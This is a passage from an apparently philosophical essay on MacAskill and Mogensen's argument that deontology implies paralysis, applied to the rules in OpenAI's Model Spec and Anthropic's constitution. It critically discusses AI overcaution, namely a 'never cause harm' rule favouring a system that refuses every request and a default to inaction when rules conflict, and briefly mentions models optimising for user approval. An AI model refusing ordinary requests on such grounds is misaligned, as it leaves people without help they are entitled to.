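MacAskill and Mogensen don't think anyone should spend their life sitting still. They present the argument as a reason to doubt its premises, and they consider several ways to avoid its conclusion.

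Lenman thinks that effects nobody can foresee normally have no bearing on whether an act is right. But it is hard to say what makes an effect unforeseeable. It can't be a probability below some fixed threshold. If you were about to press a button because its chance of killing one person was just below the threshold, and you then learned that it had the same chance of killing a million, you would surely reconsider.

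MacAskill and Mogensen answer the objection that you don't cause the distant harms because they come about through other people's choices. They argue that an arms trader should refuse to sell weapons to a murderous dictator, even though the dictator would do the killing and could buy the weapons elsewhere. They also deny that a long and mysterious chain of events removes your responsibility. If a magician's button starts an incomprehensible machine that kills a man in the front row, whoever presses the button has killed him.

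One could deny that your drive harms future people, because it arguably can't make someone worse off if they wouldn't have existed without it. But for a long time, many of the people affected would have existed anyway. For example, a motorist who exists only because of your drive could hit a pedestrian who would have existed regardless. MacAskill and Mogensen expect it to take hundreds or thousands of years before everyone affected owes their existence to the drive.

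One defence of your drive to get milk is that you could justify it to everyone. As far as anyone can tell, the drive is as likely to help any particular person as to harm them, so nobody can expect to lose by it and nobody seems entitled to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the example of an ambulance whose on-board AI won't let it brake for a pedestrian if stopping would cost more lives among the patients inside. They think it would be wrong to use this ambulance, even though everyone in the town might be safer with it.

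This seems to be the most promising of these escapes, and the ambulance example doesn't quite rule it out. Anyone who runs a town's ambulances knows that one will eventually hit somebody, but hardly anyone thinks that towns should do without them. The special ambulance seems worse because its designers have arranged for it to run people over, which nobody does by driving to the shop.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021) develops a related suggestion from David O'Brien. If the strict rule covers only harms that you intend or use as a means, it doesn't cover accidents in later centuries. But it then also no longer forbids driving over one person, as a side effect, on your way to rescue five, which most people who believe in such rules want to forbid.

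Sitting still also may not count as merely allowing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of someone and you lie there until she suffocates, you haven't just let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't totally confident that the argument requires immobility, but they suspect it would otherwise require something almost as bad, such as never making plans.

Their preferred way out is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The good you aim at is then as large as the harms you might cause. But this permits only actions with that aim, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They conclude that people who hold the standard view must either accept this very demanding morality or revise the distinction between causing and allowing harm.

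This escape also requires some actions to have foreseeably good effects on the distant future. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, nobody can identify such actions, so the escape fails.

For AI outputs, the argument is a problem for a rule such as "never cause harm", which would favour a system that refuses every request, but not for a rule against deceiving the user. A truthful answer may lead to a great many lies in the year 2200 by changing which people are conceived, but the system won't have told those lies. It can therefore follow the rule perfectly without knowing the long-run consequences of its answers.

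However, a system can say "go" or "stay" with equal honesty, so a rule against deception doesn't favour either answer. Greaves points out that any plausible moral theory gives consequences some weight, so someone who values honesty for its own sake still has to consider what happens to the woman.

### What developers ask of their models

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The Model Spec combines rules with attention to outcomes. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means both respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences.

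Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should look beyond a user's immediate approval of an answer, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises models for optimising for it. A model should consider how the user might respond to consequences she has overlooked, and may point out that she could regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its own prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. The 2025 version also covered dependence on the assistant, a slower effect on users. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), models were meant to discourage it, particularly where people were lonely or wanted personal advice.

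The new Spec is more restrictive about society's future. It warns that a model would undermine human agency by privately deciding which future society should choose, "risking paternalism or worse". This reason is about who should decide, so unlike an argument from cluelessness, it would still apply if a model could foresee the next thousand years perfectly.

OpenAI prefers rules only in some cases. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgment for situations their instructions don't cover.

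An earlier version from OpenAI (2025) told models to default to inaction if two top-level rules conflicted. This is less alarming than MacAskill and Mogensen's argument makes it sound, because the instruction covered only rare conflicts, not every request with distant effects. The rules were also mostly prohibitions, and a model can usually obey two prohibitions at once by doing nothing.

Mowshowitz describes the Spec's values as principles and rules of action, and contrasts them with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document that sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. An evaluator who took the constitution's approach would ask whether a wise and decent adviser would have given the answer. The evaluator could judge this, too, as soon as the answer appears, but two evaluators will probably agree more often about whether a statement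 was false than about whether it was wise.

### How would anyone notice a harmful rule?

People who judge by outcomes have a strong reply, which is that checking whether an answer follows a rule can't show whether the rule is good. If doctors in the 1980s had been checked against the rule "suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack", those who prescribed the heart drugs that turned out to kill people would have passed.

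The same could happen with the rule against recommendations. Every answer might follow it while people who needed a clear recommendation made bad decisions. MONA has the same weakness.

A defender of honesty can answer that lying to the woman would be wrong even if lies turned out to make people happier. That is a reasonable position on honesty, but it doesn't work for most professional standards, because they exist to benefit clients and fail at that purpose if they make clients worse off.

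A developer can therefore use a rule to judge each answer and still judge the rule by its results. It could apply the rule against recommendations to half of its users and track the outcomes for both groups. With enough users, it could detect even a small harm. But if the rule helped people for ten years and harmed their descendants for the next two hundred, the developer would conclude from the experiment that the rule was a success.
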